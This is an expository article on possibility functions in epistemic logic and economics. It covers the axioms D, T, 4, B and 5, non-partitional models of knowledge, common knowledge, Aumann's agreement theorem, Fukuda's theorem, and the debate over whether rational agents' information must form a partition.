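# Possibility functions and non-partitional models of knowledge and belief

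## Possibility functions and the axioms they satisfy

A possibility function assigns to each possible state of the world the set of states that an agent cannot rule out when in that state. Logicians, economists and computer scientists use these functions in their standard models of knowledge, in which an agent knows something when it is true in every state in that set. In the usual version, the sets form a partition, meaning that they divide all the states into non-overlapping groups. The agent's knowledge is then always true, and the agent always knows what it does and doesn't know. Non-partitional models drop the partition requirement, so their agents may overlook their own ignorance, know something without knowing that they know it, or feel certain of something false.

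### States, events and knowledge

The model begins with a set of states. Each state describes one way things might be, in every respect that matters to the problem, and exactly one state is the true one. An event is a set of states, and it occurs at a state if that state belongs to the set. For example, the event "it is raining in London" is the set of all states in which it rains in London. The intersection of two events is the event that both occur, and not-E, the set of states outside E, is the event that E does not occur.

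A possibility function P maps each state w to P(w), the set of states that the agent considers possible when w is the true state. Economists also call it a possibility correspondence. *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, gives the example of someone who walks through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news of the weather in London. San Francisco is sunny in every state the walker considers possible, while London is sunny in some of those states and rainy in others. So the walker knows that it is sunny in San Francisco but not whether it is sunny in London. An agent knows more when the set is smaller. For example, a reliable report of sun in London would add to the walker's knowledge by removing the states in which London is rainy.

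The agent knows E at w if P(w) lies inside E, and K(E) is the set of all states at which the agent knows E. Because K(E) is a set of states, it is also an event, so K can apply to it. K(K(E)) is the event that the agent knows that it knows E, and K(not-K(E)) is the event that it knows that it does not know E. The same definition works for belief. Philosophers usually reserve "knowledge" for cases where the agent cannot be wrong, but much of the mathematics is the same for both.

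### Five properties and five axioms

So far P can be any function. Logicians picture it as a set of arrows, with an arrow from w to w′ whenever w′ is in P(w). They classify possibility functions by the pattern the arrows make, and each pattern corresponds to an axiom about knowledge.

| Property of P | Axiom | Why the axiom follows |
|---|---|---|
| Serial: P(w) is never empty | D (consistency): the agent never knows the empty event | Only an empty P(w) fits inside the empty event |
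| Reflexive: w is in P(w) | T (truth): K(E) lies inside E | If all of P(w) is in E, then so is w |
| Transitive: if w′ is in P(w), then P(w′) lies inside P(w) | 4 (positive introspection): K(E) lies inside K(K(E)) | If P(w) is inside E, so is P(w′), for every w′ the agent considers possible |
| Symmetric: if w′ is in P(w), then w is in P(w′) | B: E lies inside K(not-K(not-E)) | If E occurs at w, then w is in P(w′), so at w′ the agent has not ruled E out |
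| Euclidean: if w′ is in P(w), then P(w) lies inside P(w′) | 5 (negative introspection): not-K(E) lies inside K(not-K(E)) | A state outside E that prevents knowledge of E at w is also in P(w′) and prevents it there |

Axiom 4 means that an agent who knows a proposition knows that it knows it, and axiom 5 means that an agent who does not know a proposition knows that it does not. Axiom B, the least intuitive of the five, means that if a proposition is true, the agent knows that it has not ruled that proposition out.

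Conversely, each axiom implies its matching property, provided that every set of states counts as an event. For T and 4, let E be P(w), which the agent knows at w by definition. If knowledge is always true, w must be in P(w). If the agent always knows what it knows, then it knows P(w) at every w′ in P(w), which is transitivity. For D, if P(w) were empty, the agent would know every event at w, including the empty one. For B, let E contain only w. For 5, suppose that w′ and v are both in P(w) but v is not in P(w′), and let E be every state except v. At w the agent does not know E, but it considers w′ possible, where it would know E. It therefore does not know at w that it does not know E, which contradicts 5.

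Logicians have names for common combinations of these axioms. S4 has truth and positive introspection. KD45 has consistency and both kinds of introspection but not truth, and researchers tend to use it to model belief. S5 has truth and both kinds of introspection. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, Geanakoplos (2021) calls truth "nondelusion" and positive introspection "knowing that you know", which are common terms in economics.

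S5 is the logic of partitions, and truth and negative introspection (axiom 5) are enough to produce one. If w′ is in P(w), then P(w) lies inside P(w′) by axiom 5. By truth, w is in P(w), so it is also in P(w′). Axiom 5 then implies that P(w′) lies inside P(w), and the two sets are equal. It follows that if P(w) and P(v) share a state u, both equal P(u) and hence each other. Any two possibility sets are therefore identical or disjoint, and together they cover all the states because each state belongs to its own possibility set. So they form a partition, and P(w) is the cell that contains w.

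The converse is easier to prove. In a partition, every state in a cell has the same possibility set, so all five properties hold. Truth and negative introspection therefore imply positive introspection. *Completeness and Complexity*, the next chapter of the same textbook, also states that a function that is serial, symmetric and transitive must be partitional.

A non-partitional model must violate truth or negative introspection. Positive introspection can also fail, but only if one of those two fails.

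### Three small examples

Three tiny models show the main ways of doing this.

Geanakoplos describes scientists studying an ozone layer that is either decaying (state a) or intact (state b). If it were decaying, they would notice gamma rays and work out the cause, so at a they know that it is decaying, and P(a) = {a}. If it is intact, there are no gamma rays, but nobody notices their absence because nobody thought to look. At b the scientists therefore cannot tell which state they are in, and P(b) = {a, b}.

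By the definition of K, the agent knows {a} only at a, never knows {b}, and knows {a, b} everywhere. Truth holds because each state is in its own possibility set. Positive introspection also holds, because {a} is the only event the agent knows at one state but not the other, and it knows {a} at a, where it considers only a possible. The agent therefore satisfies S4. Negative introspection fails at b. The agent does not know {a} there, and it does not know that it does not, because the event that it does not know {a} is {b}, which it never knows. Axiom B also fails at b, because b is the true state but the agent, considering a possible, cannot be sure that it has not excluded b.

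The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* illustrates the same contrast with the Sherlock Holmes story about the dog that didn't bark. If the dog had barked, both Holmes and Watson would have realised that there had been an intruder. Holmes infers from the dog's silence that there was no intruder, so his possibility sets form a partition, whereas Watson draws no conclusion from the silence.

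The **overlap** example has three states, with P(a) = P(b) = {a, b} and P(c) = {b, c}. One can think of the agent as receiving the evidence "not c" at a and b, and "not a" at c. Each piece of evidence is true when the agent receives it, and both are compatible with b.

Truth holds again, but positive introspection now fails. The agent knows {b, c} only at c. At b its possibility set is {a, b}, so it does not rule out a. Because the agent considers b possible at c, it does not know there that it knows {b, c}. Negative introspection also fails at c. The agent does not know {a, b} there, but it considers b possible, and at b it would know {a, b}, so it does not know that it does not know {a, b}. Axiom B fails too, so only truth and consistency hold among the five axioms.

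A possibility function can satisfy truth but violate positive introspection even when none of its possibility sets partially overlap. Geanakoplos calls a possibility function nested when any two possibility sets are either disjoint or one contains the other, and gives the example P(a) = P(c) = {a, b, c} and P(b) = {b, c}. These sets are nested because {b, c} lies within {a, b, c}. But at b the agent knows {b, c} and still considers c possible, even though it would not know {b, c} at c. This example shows why later results about betting and the value of information have to treat nesting and introspection as separate conditions.

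A possibility function can represent a mistaken belief. Suppose there are two states, a and b, with P(a) = P(b) = {a}. The agent is sure of a even when the true state is b. *Completeness and Complexity* gives the example of Fred, a father who refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs, even if the son does. Fred might say that he knows his son is drug-free, since the son is drug-free in every state Fred considers possible.

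Here P(a) = P(b) = {a}, so the agent "knows" {a} at both states. Truth fails because {a} is false at b. Both introspection axioms hold because P is the same at every state, so the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs are always right. Consistency holds because no possibility set is empty, and the model therefore satisfies KD45. Axiom B fails at b because the event {b} is true there but the agent wrongly rules it out.

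| Example | D | T | 4 | B | 5 | Strongest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent signal | yes | yes | yes | no | no | S4 |
| Overlap | yes | yes | no | no | no | T |
| Mistaken belief | yes | no | yes | no | yes | KD45 |

A KD45 agent cannot detect its own errors. At every state it considers possible, it has the same possibility set as it actually has, and that state belongs to the set. Its beliefs are therefore all true at the states it considers possible, so it is certain that it makes no mistakes. *Completeness and Complexity* shows that one can always picture a single-agent KD45 model as one "real" state together with a fixed set of states that the agent considers possible, which may not include the real one.

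The mistaken-belief model also shows that the match between axioms and properties depends on which events there are. The same chapter considers a two-state model with exactly these arrows and a language with a single basic sentence p, true at both states. No sentence in that language, however many "knows" it contains, distinguishes the two states, and every sentence provable in S5 is true throughout the model even though P is not reflexive. The agent is wrong about which state it is in, but no sentence in the language expresses the mistake. If p is instead true at a and false at b, the truth axiom fails. Logicians therefore state the correspondence for the bare structure of states and arrows, under every assignment of truth values to the basic sentences. Economists, who work directly with sets of states, usually get the same effect by counting every set as an event.

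### What no choice of P can remove

Some properties of K hold for any P. If P(w) lies inside E, it lies inside every event that contains E, so an agent who knows E knows everything E implies. If P(w) lies inside both E and F, it lies inside their intersection, so an agent who knows two things knows their conjunction. P(w) always lies inside the set of all states, so the agent knows whatever is true at every state.

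An agent modelled by a possibility function knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and *A Model for Knowledge* describes it as a seemingly unavoidable result of the possible-worlds approach. On the chapter's preferred, weaker reading, "the agent knows E" means that E follows from the agent's information, whether or not the agent has worked it out. Logical omniscience is harmless on that reading, but failures of introspection become harder to interpret, because they can no longer be explained as failures to work something out.

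Non-partitional models therefore capture only some kinds of imperfect reasoning. The silent-signal agent makes no use of the fact that it received no signal, yet it draws every consequence of the possibility set it has. Changing P alone does not capture someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic but has not found a proof of some theorem, as long as the theorem is true at every state.

### Common knowledge

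When there are several agents, each has its own possibility function and its own K over the same states. An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an example in which two agents can both know an event, and both know that they both know it, without the event being common knowledge. There are six states, numbered 1 to 6. Ann's partition is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6} and Bob's is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5}, {6}. Let E = {3, 4, 5, 6}. Ann knows E at 4, 5 and 6, and Bob knows it at 3, 4, 5 and 6, so both know it at {4, 5, 6}. At 4, however, Bob considers 3 possible, and Ann does not know E at 3, so both know that both know E only at {5, 6}. At 5, Ann considers 4 possible, so the next level of mutual knowledge holds only at {6}. The set shrinks no further, because at 6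 both agents know exactly which state they are in. E is therefore common knowledge only at 6, although at 5 both agents know it and both know that both know it.

Checking infinitely many levels is awkward, and there is a shortcut. An event is self-evident to an agent who knows it whenever it occurs, which is to say that E lies inside K(E). An event is public if it is self-evident to every agent. In models where the truth axiom holds, an event E is common knowledge at w exactly when w belongs to some public event F that lies inside E. For if F is public, then at every state in F everyone knows F, so everyone knows that everyone knows F, and so on upwards; and whatever the agents know about F at any level they also know about the larger event E. In the other direction, start from E and keep only the states where everyone knows it, then only those where everyone knows that, and continue. With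 finitely many states the process must come to rest, as it did at {6}, and the set on which it rests is public. (If agents can have false beliefs the definitions need some care, which is a matter for the logic of common belief.)

With partitions, the smallest public event around a state is the set of states reachable from it through Ann's and Bob's cells. Liang imagines an ant that can walk anywhere within a cell of Ann's partition, switch to Bob's partition at the same state, walk anywhere within that cell, and so on. Starting at 1, the ant can reach 2 and 3 through Ann's cell, then 4 through Bob's, then 5 through Ann's, but never 6. The sets of states it can reach form a partition, here {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6}, called the meet of Ann's and Bob's partitions. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2013), in *Proof of Proposition 2.17*, prove that an event is common knowledge at w exactly when it contains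 the cell of the meet around w. If the ant can reach a state outside the event from w, retracing its path gives a chain of the form "Ann cannot rule out that Bob cannot rule out that Ann does not know it".

All this assumes that Ann knows how Bob's possibility set depends on the state, and that Bob knows how Ann's does. Robert Aumann, the game theorist who brought this model of knowledge into economics, argued that the assumption does not make the model less general, because a full description of a state already includes what each person learns there.

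### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann defined common knowledge to prove a theorem about probability. Suppose that two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities over the states before either receives any information. Each then learns which cell of their own partition contains the true state and updates by Bayes' rule, so that the posterior probability of an event A is the share of the cell's prior probability that falls in A. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if the two posteriors for A are common knowledge, they are equal, even if the two people have quite different information.

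The proof works by averaging. Suppose it is common knowledge at the true state that Ann's posterior for A is q and Bob's is r. Then there is a public event F, containing the true state, throughout which Ann's posterior is q and Bob's is r. Since F is public, it contains all of every cell of Ann's that it overlaps, so it is a union of her cells. For each such cell C, the prior probability of A ∩ C is q times that of C. Summing over these cells shows that the prior probability of A ∩ F is q times that of F. F is also a union of Bob's cells, so the same argument shows that the prior probability of A ∩ F is r times that of F. Therefore q = r.

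The addition works because Ann's cells do not overlap, so the sum includes each state of F exactly once. With possibility sets like those in the overlap example, the sum would include state b twice, so the addition could fail for agents without partitions.

Common knowledge is a much stronger condition than mutual awareness, as an example from Aumann shows. There are four equally likely states. Ann's partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, Bob's is {1, 2, 3}, {4}, and the event A is {1, 4}. At state 1, Ann gives A a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3. Bob knows Ann's posterior because it is 1/2 in every state, and Ann knows Bob's because it is 1/3 at both states she considers possible. But Bob considers state 3 possible, and at state 3 Ann would consider state 4 possible, so she would not know whether Bob's posterior was 1/3 or 1. Bob's posterior is therefore not common knowledge, and the theorem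 does not apply, even though Ann and Bob know each other's posteriors and disagree.

If people state their posteriors aloud and keep revising, they do reach agreement, though it can take a while. In another of Liang's examples, there are nine equally likely states. Bob's partition is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and Carly's is {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}. The true state is 1, and they each state the probability of {3, 4}. Bob says 1/3 and Carly says 1/2. Neither learns anything new, so both repeat their answers. If Bob's cell had been {4, 5, 6}, he would have learned from Carly's 1/2 that the state was 4 and changed his answer to 1. Because he repeats 1/3, Carly concludes that the state is 1, 2 or 3 and changes her answer to 1/3. She has learned from something that did not happen, which the silent-signal agent fails to do.

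People can agree on a probability without pooling what they know. Suppose there are four equally likely states, Ann has the partition {1, 2}, {3, 4}, and Bob has the partition {1, 3}, {2, 4}. Each assigns probability 1/2 to the event {1, 4} at every state, so announcing it tells the other person nothing. If the true state were 1 and they shared their evidence, both would know that the state was 1 and therefore that {1, 4} had occurred.

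Aumann called the result mathematically trivial once the framework was in place. He also noted that people who respect one another still disagree, and suggested that they may suspect each other of systematic errors in handling information. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him in conversation that people may disregard unpleasant information. A person who always did so would have possibility sets like those of the silent-signal agent, with bad news playing the role of the missing gamma rays.

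### Where the theory came from

The usual starting point of the field is Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work on the logic of knowledge and belief. Around the same time, Saul Kripke developed the general method of interpreting modal logics by states and arrows. Aumann's 1976 paper used partitions and no logic. Bacharach (1985), in *Some extensions of a claim of Aumann in an axiomatic model of knowledge*, joined the two traditions. He began with an operator K on events and showed that a partition can be recovered from it if it satisfies the S5 axioms, a result summarised by Levin (2006) in *Knowledge and Equilibrium*. According to Samet (1990), in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, Bacharach also pointed out the more general structures that appear without negative introspection. Samet's paper proved that agents of that kind still cannot agree to disagree. In infinite settings, Samet (2009),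 in *S5 knowledge without partitions*, constructed knowledge operators that satisfy every S5 axiom but come from no partition, because they apply only to some of the sets of states.

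## The case for partitions: an agent that understands its own information

At b, the silent-signal agent considers both a and b possible. But at a it would have received a signal, and it has received none. An agent that knew this about itself could conclude that the state is b. Defenders of partitions hold that a rational agent can always reason this way, and therefore that only agents who don't use all their information have non-partitional possibility sets.

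### Learning from what one knows

In general, the agent asks what its possibility set would have been at each state w′. If P(w′) differs from P(w), the set it actually has, then w′ is not the true state and the agent can discard it. That leaves the states w′ with P(w′) = P(w). Every state has exactly one possibility set, so it belongs to exactly one such group, and the groups form a partition for any P. Geanakoplos argues that an agent aware of its own errors would replace P with this partition. In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, the economists Dekel and Gul likewise reason that a person who thought she had non-partitional information would refine it until it was partitional.

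In the silent-signal example the groups are {a} and {b}, so the agent always knows the state, as Holmes would. In the overlap example they are {a, b} and {c}. An agent with the evidence "not a" realises that at b it would have had the evidence "not c", so it concludes that the state is c.

When the truth axiom holds, this reasoning can only add to the agent's knowledge. If P(w′) = P(w), then w′ belongs to P(w′) and therefore to P(w), so the whole group lies inside the agent's original possibility set. An agent with false beliefs may instead have to become less certain. The mistaken-belief agent has the possibility set {a} at both states, so its group is {a, b}, which it cannot reach by discarding states from {a}. If it understood its own function, it would see that it ends up certain of a whichever state is true, and it would have to consider b possible as well.

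An agent can also learn from its own choices. Suppose that a and b are equally likely, and the silent-signal agent is offered a bet that wins 1 at a and loses 2 at b. It accepts at a. At b it considers both states possible, expects to lose 1/2 on average, and declines. If it knows that this is its plan, it can infer from its refusal that the state is b. Suppose it is also offered a second bet, which wins 1 at b and loses 2 at a. At b it declines this bet for the same reason. Once it notices that it is declining both, however, it infers b and wants to accept the second. Geanakoplos therefore says that an agent who takes its information at face value may not know what it is doing.

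### Facts about the agent's own mind

Many ordinary situations look like counterexamples, because the things a person might learn overlap. *Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) describes a game in which someone hides a ball under one of three cups, each equally likely. The player hopes to sneak a look under whichever cup is nearest at the right moment, but does not know which cup that will be or whether the attempt will succeed. The player might learn any of seven things about the ball: that it is under a particular cup (three possibilities), that it is not under a particular cup (three more), or nothing at all. "Not cup 1" and "not cup 2" are both true if the ball is under cup 3, so these seven propositions do not form a partition.

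Gallow gives the defender of partitions a reply. The player will learn something about the ball, but a rational player will also learn how their own probabilities have changed. The full list of possibilities must therefore say both where the ball is and how the player has updated. Gallow supposes that the seven updates are equally likely, which gives these prior probabilities:

| The player updates on | Ball under cup 1 | Ball under cup 2 | Ball under cup 3 |
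|---|---|---|---|
| "Cup 1" | 6/42 | 0 | 0 |
| "Cup 2" | 0 | 6/42 | 0 |
| "Cup 3" | 0 | 0 | 6/42 |
| "Not cup 1" | 0 | 3/42 | 3/42 |
| "Not cup 2" | 3/42 | 0 | 3/42 |
| "Not cup 3" | 3/42 | 3/42 | 0 |
| Nothing | 2/42 | 2/42 | 2/42 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose the ball is under cup 2 and the player looks under cup 1. If "not cup 1" is all the player learns, conditioning on it deletes the first column and scales up the rest. Cups 2 and 3 get probability 1/2 each, which is sensible. But the player is left very confused about what has just happened. The "not cup 1" row gets only 6/28, while the "cup 2" and "cup 3" rows together get 12/28. So the player, having just looked under an empty cup, thinks there is a 43% chance that they have found out exactly where the ball is.

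If the player also learns "I have updated on 'not cup 1'", only that row remains possible. Cups 2 and 3 still have probability 1/2 each, and the confusion is gone. The player always updates in exactly one of the seven ways, so the rows form a partition even though the propositions about the ball do not.

Hammond (1996), in *How Restrictive Are Information Partitions*, takes the same approach with an example from R. Duncan Luce. Imagine 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. A drinker cannot tell any cup from its neighbour but can easily tell the first from the last, so the amounts that the drinker cannot tell apart do not sort into separate groups. Hammond adds the drinker's impression of sweetness to the description of the state. In his version, one impression is compatible with anything from half a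 cube to one and a half, and the next with anything from one cube to two. Because a cup with one and a quarter cubes can produce either impression, the amount of sugar alone does not determine what the drinker considers possible. The amount and the impression together do, and all the pairs with the same impression form one cell of a partition.

Enlarging the set of states can give a different answer from refining P. In the overlap example, b always produces the evidence "not c", so an agent who understands P can infer c from "not a". If b sometimes produced "not c" and sometimes "not a", the enlarged set would contain two versions of b, one for each piece of evidence, and an agent with the evidence "not a" would rightly remain unsure between b and c. We therefore can't call overlapping evidence an error until we know whether the original states left out something that the agent can observe.

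But adding facts about the agent's mind cannot explain away every non-partition. When an agent conditions on the cells of a partition, its posteriors, weighted by the probability of having each one, average to its prior. Philosophers call this the reflection principle. The three-cups player satisfies it even without the introspective evidence: Gallow notes that it holds for all 4,096 propositions that one can form from the table's twelve non-zero cells. More generally, *Superconditioning* (2024) shows that one can represent a change from a prior to a set of posteriors as conditioning exactly when a general form of reflection connects them. Suppose a and b are equally likely, and the silent-signal agent conditions on its possibility set at face value. Its probability for a is then 1 at a and 1/2 at b, which averages to 3/4, although its prior for a was 1/2. No extra facts about its mental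 state could turn this into conditioning the same prior on a partition.

### Fukuda's theorem

Fukuda (2019), in *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets*, derives partitions without assuming anything about introspection or truth in P itself. The agent has a prior μ and a possibility function P, and at each state w it has a posterior t(w), which gives each event E a probability t(w, E). Nothing says yet that the posterior comes from Bayes' rule. Fukuda imposes three conditions:

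- **Invariance:** the prior probability of every event equals its expected posterior probability. With finitely many states, μ(E) is the sum of μ(v) t(v, E) over all states v.
- **Entailment:** the agent is certain of whatever it knows, so t(w, P(w)) = 1.
- **Self-Evidence:** the agent knows its own posterior. If it considers v possible at w, then t(v) = t(w).

He also assumes that every possibility set has positive prior probability and that the posteriors are ordinary probability measures, which add up over non-overlapping events. The theorem is that these conditions hold exactly when the possibility sets almost surely form a partition and each posterior is the prior conditioned on the current possibility set. If there are finitely or countably many states, each state has positive probability, and every set of states is an event, then P is partitional without the "almost surely" qualification.

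The finite case has a short proof. Fix a state w and let C be the set of states at which the agent has the same posterior as at w. By Self-Evidence, the agent has the same posterior at every state in a possibility set. So for v in C, P(v) lies inside C, and by Entailment t(v, C) = 1. For v outside C, P(v) lies wholly outside C, so t(v, C) = 0.

Now apply Invariance to the event E ∩ C. States outside C contribute nothing to the sum, and every state in C contributes the same posterior, so

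μ(E ∩ C) = μ(C) t(w, E ∩ C) = μ(C) t(w, E).

Dividing by μ(C) shows that t(w, E) is the prior probability of E given C, which is Bayes' rule. Now let E be P(w). The agent is certain of P(w), so P(w) contains all of C's probability. P(w) also lies inside C, and no state has probability zero, so P(w) = C. The sets C form a partition because every state has exactly one posterior.

Every non-partitional agent in such a model therefore violates at least one condition. The table shows which ones fail when the states a, b and c are equally likely and the agent conditions on its possibility set at face value. The last row describes the three-cups player without the introspective evidence.

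| Example | Invariance | Entailment | Self-Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent signal | no: a has prior 1/2, average posterior 3/4 | yes | no: at b it considers a possible, where its posterior would differ |
| Overlap | no: b has prior 1/3, average posterior 1/2 | yes | no: at c it considers b possible, where its posterior would differ |
| Mistaken belief | no: a has prior 1/2, average posterior 1 | yes | yes |
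| Three cups | yes | yes | no: it cannot tell how it has updated |

The silent-signal agent does not have to condition at face value, though, and with other posteriors it could satisfy any two of the conditions. If it were certain of a at a and certain of b at b, its posteriors would average correctly and it would be certain of everything it knew, but at b it would not know its own posterior. If it kept its prior at both states, it would satisfy Invariance and Self-Evidence, but at a it would know {a} while giving a a probability of only 1/2. If it were certain of a at both states, only Invariance would fail. Fukuda also mentions the option of letting the posteriors be something other than ordinary probabilities.

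The words "almost surely" matter in infinite models. In one of Fukuda's examples, a number is drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. If the number is rational, or is at least 1/2, the agent considers only irrational numbers possible. Otherwise it considers every number possible. Its posterior is the same whichever number is drawn, because the rational numbers have probability zero, and all three conditions hold. Yet truth fails when the number is rational, and both kinds of introspection fail as well. When the number is at least 1/2, the agent knows that the number is irrational without knowing that it knows, so positive introspection fails with probability 1/2. These failures occur even though each possibility set differs from a partition cell only by a set of probability zero.

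Fukuda warns economists about a consequence of the finite and countable cases. Game theorists sometimes want to study players who believe, perhaps wrongly, that their opponents are rational. If they add a prior and posteriors that meet the three conditions, and give every state positive probability, the players' beliefs become knowledge and cannot be wrong. The same assumptions also rule out a person who overlooks their own ignorance.

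### Probability without a partition

Economists who work with non-partitional agents usually give them a prior, let them condition on their possibility sets, and have them choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Dekel and Gul (1997) object that essentially no results justify "stapling traditional frameworks together with non-partitions". The agents do not know what they know, yet they have a prior over all the states and apply Bayes' rule to it correctly.

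Part of the trouble is that the agent could not have made its plans beforehand. To work out what it would do at each state, and how well that would turn out on average, it would have to know P. But an agent that knew P would refine it. Dekel and Gul conclude that a non-partitional agent's expected payoff, calculated before it receives information, has meaning for the analyst but not for the agent. Fukuda's theorem explains the mismatch more exactly. When Invariance fails, the agent's later probabilities do not average out to its prior, so the choices it makes after receiving information can look bad when judged by that prior.

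With several agents the assumptions become stranger. Each player knows every opponent's possibility function but not its own. Each also knows what its opponents think its function is, and believes they are mistaken when they are right. Dekel and Gul see no reason why people's errors should be confined to their own information. They also report that the game theorist Drew Fudenberg doubted that players could learn enough from experience to reach an equilibrium without also learning how their own information works.

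They also find arguments from examples unconvincing. Courts tell jurors to ignore a defendant's decision not to testify, and one might model an obedient juror as someone who draws no conclusion from silence. That would justify a particular non-partition in the courtroom, but it would not show that the same person ignores silence when trading shares, much less that economists should study every possibility function that satisfies truth and positive introspection.

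This complaint is about missing foundations, which someone could in principle supply. Gallow's paper, for instance, proposes a different updating rule for agents whose evidence overlaps. The complaint is most damaging when an economist keeps Bayes' rule and equilibrium only because they are familiar.

### Does a rational agent know its own information?

To deduce the state from its own information, an agent must know both the function P and which possibility set it currently has. In the silent-signal example, the second requirement fails at state b. The agent has the set {a, b} only at b, so the event that it has this set is {b}, which the agent never knows. Assuming that it does know this event would change the model.

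Gallow generalizes the point. If evidence is always true, the possible pieces of total evidence form a partition exactly when an agent's evidence always entails what its total evidence is. Someone who rejects partitions already denies that evidence always entails this, and the deduction gives them no independent reason to accept that it does.

Fukuda's theorem requires only that the agent know how confident it is, but it is more circular than it looks. In a finite model where every state has positive probability, an agent that conditions at face value has a different posterior for each possibility set, so knowing the posterior amounts to knowing the set. If truth also holds, Self-Evidence alone is enough to make P a partition. Fukuda notes that Hintikka, whose book founded the field, rejected this condition. Invariance is also open to dispute, since *Superconditioning* describes wide agreement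 that reflection does not hold in general.

Aumann argues that a complete state already includes what each person learns there. This settles which possibility set the agent has at each state, but it does not make the assumption true by definition. A complete description of b could include the fact that the agent has the set {a, b} and does not realise it. Dekel and Gul add that the argument does not show that a complete model exists or how to build one, and the usual method, in which each state is a list of true sentences, produces partitions because the sentences about knowledge must obey the S5 axioms. Hammond states explicitly that his enlarged set of states yields a partition for an agent who is always fully aware of its own mental state. If the coffee drinker could confuse two neighbouring impressions of sweetness, the same problem would arise in the enlarged set.

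The assumption is more defensible as an idealisation. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the standard account of updating treats an agent as perfectly sensitive to some aspect of the world, certain to update on E if E is true and certain not to if it is false. Some real situations come close. Dekel and Gul imagine two oil firms that may each take one soil sample from a tract of land. Published experiments have established how likely oil is and how the samples vary with whether oil is present. A geologist reading the result knows which results were possible and which one came up, so a partition is the natural model. The ozone scientists differ because they never thought to look for gamma rays. Dekel and Gul reply that it is then unclear in what sense the scientists consider state a possible, and they prefer to model the scientists with a partition and a mistaken prior.

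Gallow treats the assumption as a norm. He asks whether a rational person may foresee getting some total evidence without also getting the evidence that it is their total evidence. Even if this could never happen, he argues, planning depends on whether the person can rule it out in advance. The norm is persuasive when the agent can tell what they have learned. A player who has just looked under cup 1 and can't say whether they found the ball has made some kind of mistake, and Gallow expects that most opponents of partitions would grant the player introspective evidence in a case this simple. They have in mind less transparent cases, such as a glance at a distant unmarked clock, where even a careful observer may be unable to tell exactly how much they have learned. A norm that requires the observer to know this anyway needs a further argument, because neither the deduction nor Fukuda's theorem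 shows that the observer can know it.

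## The case for non-partitions as a model of limited reasoners

The economists who first took up non-partitions, including Bacharach, Shin, Samet and Geanakoplos, could use them without settling what a perfectly rational agent would know. A non-partition can describe someone who has clear goals and acts on them but misses part of what their information implies. Geanakoplos thinks most people in an economy are more like Watson than Holmes, but no less purposeful. His agent may reason badly, but it still picks the action with the highest expected payoff, so an economist who knows its possibility function can predict what it will do at every state.

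### Six kinds of error

One of the six errors that Geanakoplos wants such a theory to cover is that people often take messages at face value. An employee who receives an order for 100 widgets could infer a good deal about the boss's mood or the state of the widget trade, but may simply make the widgets. Prices are a stronger example. A shopper can easily add up the cost of a basket of goods, but would need far longer to deduce what weather around the world must have produced those prices. A Bayesian agent who adds up the cost must also make the deduction about the weather.

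People also overlook things that do not happen, as the ozone scientists do. They ignore unpleasant news, and they forget. They learn that some propositions are true by finding proofs, but they do not learn that a proposition is false when they fail to find a proof of it. They also cannot imagine some states of the world.

The silent-signal example fits several of these errors. State a can mean that the agent's favourite horse is winning, rather than that the ozone layer is decaying. The agent is then left in doubt at b because it could not face the news about the horse. If a means that a theorem is true, the agent is in doubt at b because it found no proof.

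These errors break the partition because they are one-sided. Scientists who never noticed gamma rays would consider both a and b possible in either state, which gives a partition with a single cell. Ignorance alone never takes an agent outside the standard theory. The silent-signal agent falls outside it because it learns from the signal but not from its absence.

Unimaginable states are harder to represent. If the agent can never imagine a state, Geanakoplos leaves it out of every possibility set. If the agent merely fails to think of the state when it occurs, Geanakoplos leaves it out of the possibility set at that state. Either way, the truth axiom fails at that state, because the agent is certain there that the state has not occurred. The mistaken-belief example represented Fred, the father who rules out that his son takes drugs, in the same way. But Fred has an opinion about whether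 his son takes drugs, whereas a person who has never thought of a possibility has no opinion about it. P is the same for both of them, which is a first sign that possibility functions may be poorly suited to describing failures of imagination.

### Remembering things in order

Two agents that each receive two reports show how much these errors can differ. Each report is good (G) or bad (B), so there are four states. One agent remembers good reports and disregards bad ones. The other remembers both reports when they match, because the pattern is simple. When they differ, it remembers only that the first was good if the good report came first, and remembers nothing if the bad one came first.

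| Reports received | Possible for the agent who disregards bad news | Possible for the agent who remembers in order |
|---|---|---|
| GG | GG | GG |
| GB | GG, GB | GG, GB |
| BG | GG, BG | all four |
| BB | all four | BB |

Neither agent ever mistakes a good report for a bad one, so truth holds. Positive introspection also holds for both. Here it means that if an agent remembers certain reports at one state, it also remembers them, perhaps along with others, at every other state where those reports are the same. Negative introspection fails for both. At GB, for example, each considers GG possible, although at GG it would have known more.

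Only the second agent's possibility sets are nested. The first agent's sets at GB and BG share the state GG, but neither contains the other. This agent remembers only the first report at GB and only the second at BG, so its memory follows no fixed order. The second agent never remembers the second report without the first.

Geanakoplos proves that this holds in general. Suppose the facts come in a fixed order, and at each state the agent remembers how the first few turned out, with the number varying from state to state. Say it remembers three facts at one state and five at another. If the first three turned out the same way at both, then every state compatible with the five is also compatible with the three, so the first state's possibility set contains the second's. If any of the first three turned out differently, no state is compatible with both memories, so the sets are disjoint.

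Conversely, every nested possibility function that satisfies truth describes an agent with this kind of memory. We can find a suitable list of facts by asking whether the true state belongs to the agent's largest possibility set, then to the next largest, and so on, stopping at the set the agent actually has. Because the sets are nested, the answers leave exactly the states in that set possible.

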